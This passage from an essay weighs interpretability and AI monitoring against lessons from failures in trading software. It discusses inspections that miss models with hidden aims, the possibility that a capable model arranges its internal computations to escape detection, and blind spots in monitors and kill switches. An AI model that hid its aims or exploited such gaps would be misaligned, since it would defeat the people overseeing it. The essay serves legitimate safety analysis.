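That is a big improvement on 10%, but it is still a serious risk for a model that will manage 100,000 accounts. The 80% figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one, because there is no independent record of an ordinary model's aims to check the inspection's results against. A capable model might also learn to arrange its internal computations in ways the tools do not detect. Behavioural tests would reduce the risk further if they catch models that the inspection misses.

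Some interpretability researchers have lowered their ambitions for reasons like these. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why a team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to understand models completely. The team now prefers work that serves a specific safety goal and that it can test on current models. Nanda gives the example of Anthropic's research on whether a model can tell when it is being tested, where a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

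Cammarata's findings support Amodei's side because they suggest that tangled neurons, a long-standing concern, are a smaller obstacle than most researchers had thought. But people often overlook faults even in programs they can read in full, and clearer neurons do not remove that problem.

### Readers that never stop

Most people in the trading cases read code slowly and seldom, and nobody read it while trading was going wrong except to search for a fault. AI systems can read all day, so one could have opened Knight's 97 e-mails as they arrived, looked up Power Peg and searched all eight servers before the market opened. This weakens any argument that relies on how badly tired or busy people read.

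A monitor can also examine a model's internal activity while the model makes a decision. Aldridge and Krawciw propose a kill switch that depends on internal signs of confidence instead of the model's self-reports. Such a switch would combine interpretability with a hard limit. An agent that takes four minutes to decide also leaves plenty of time to check an order before it goes out, which high-frequency traders never did.

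False alarms would be a problem, as they were at Knight and Citigroup. Suppose 150,000 agents each make a decision every four minutes during a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, for a total of about 14.6 million decisions. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise more than 14,000 false alarms a day. People could not investigate them all, but a slower AI system that uses more computing power could check most of them first. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons can detect harmful text using little computing power. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than detectors trained on labelled examples.

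Even a perfect monitor would only cover the agents it was attached to. In the simulated market, a monitor attached to one agent would have recorded a cautious investor selling 300 shares after alarming news, which gives little reason to intervene. The monitor could have detected the danger only with information showing that hundreds of other agents were about to do the same.

### The failures that reading prevented

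The trading record also understates how often reading code prevented failures, because when an engineer found and corrected a dangerous line, there was usually no accident to investigate. The smart contract contests are an exception, since readers found 341 faults in them before the contracts went into use.

A few well-documented failures of readable trading systems show that interpretability alone is not enough. But nobody can use them to estimate how much interpretability will help, so a company would be wrong to conclude from Knight Capital's accident that it should spend nothing on understanding its models.

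AI companies could collect better evidence than trading firms did. They could record every inspection of a model, including those that found nothing, and what they changed as a result. They could also run many versions of the exercise Amodei describes, with different flaws and with some teams working without interpretability tools. Basili and Selby's experiment with code readers and testers would be a good template.
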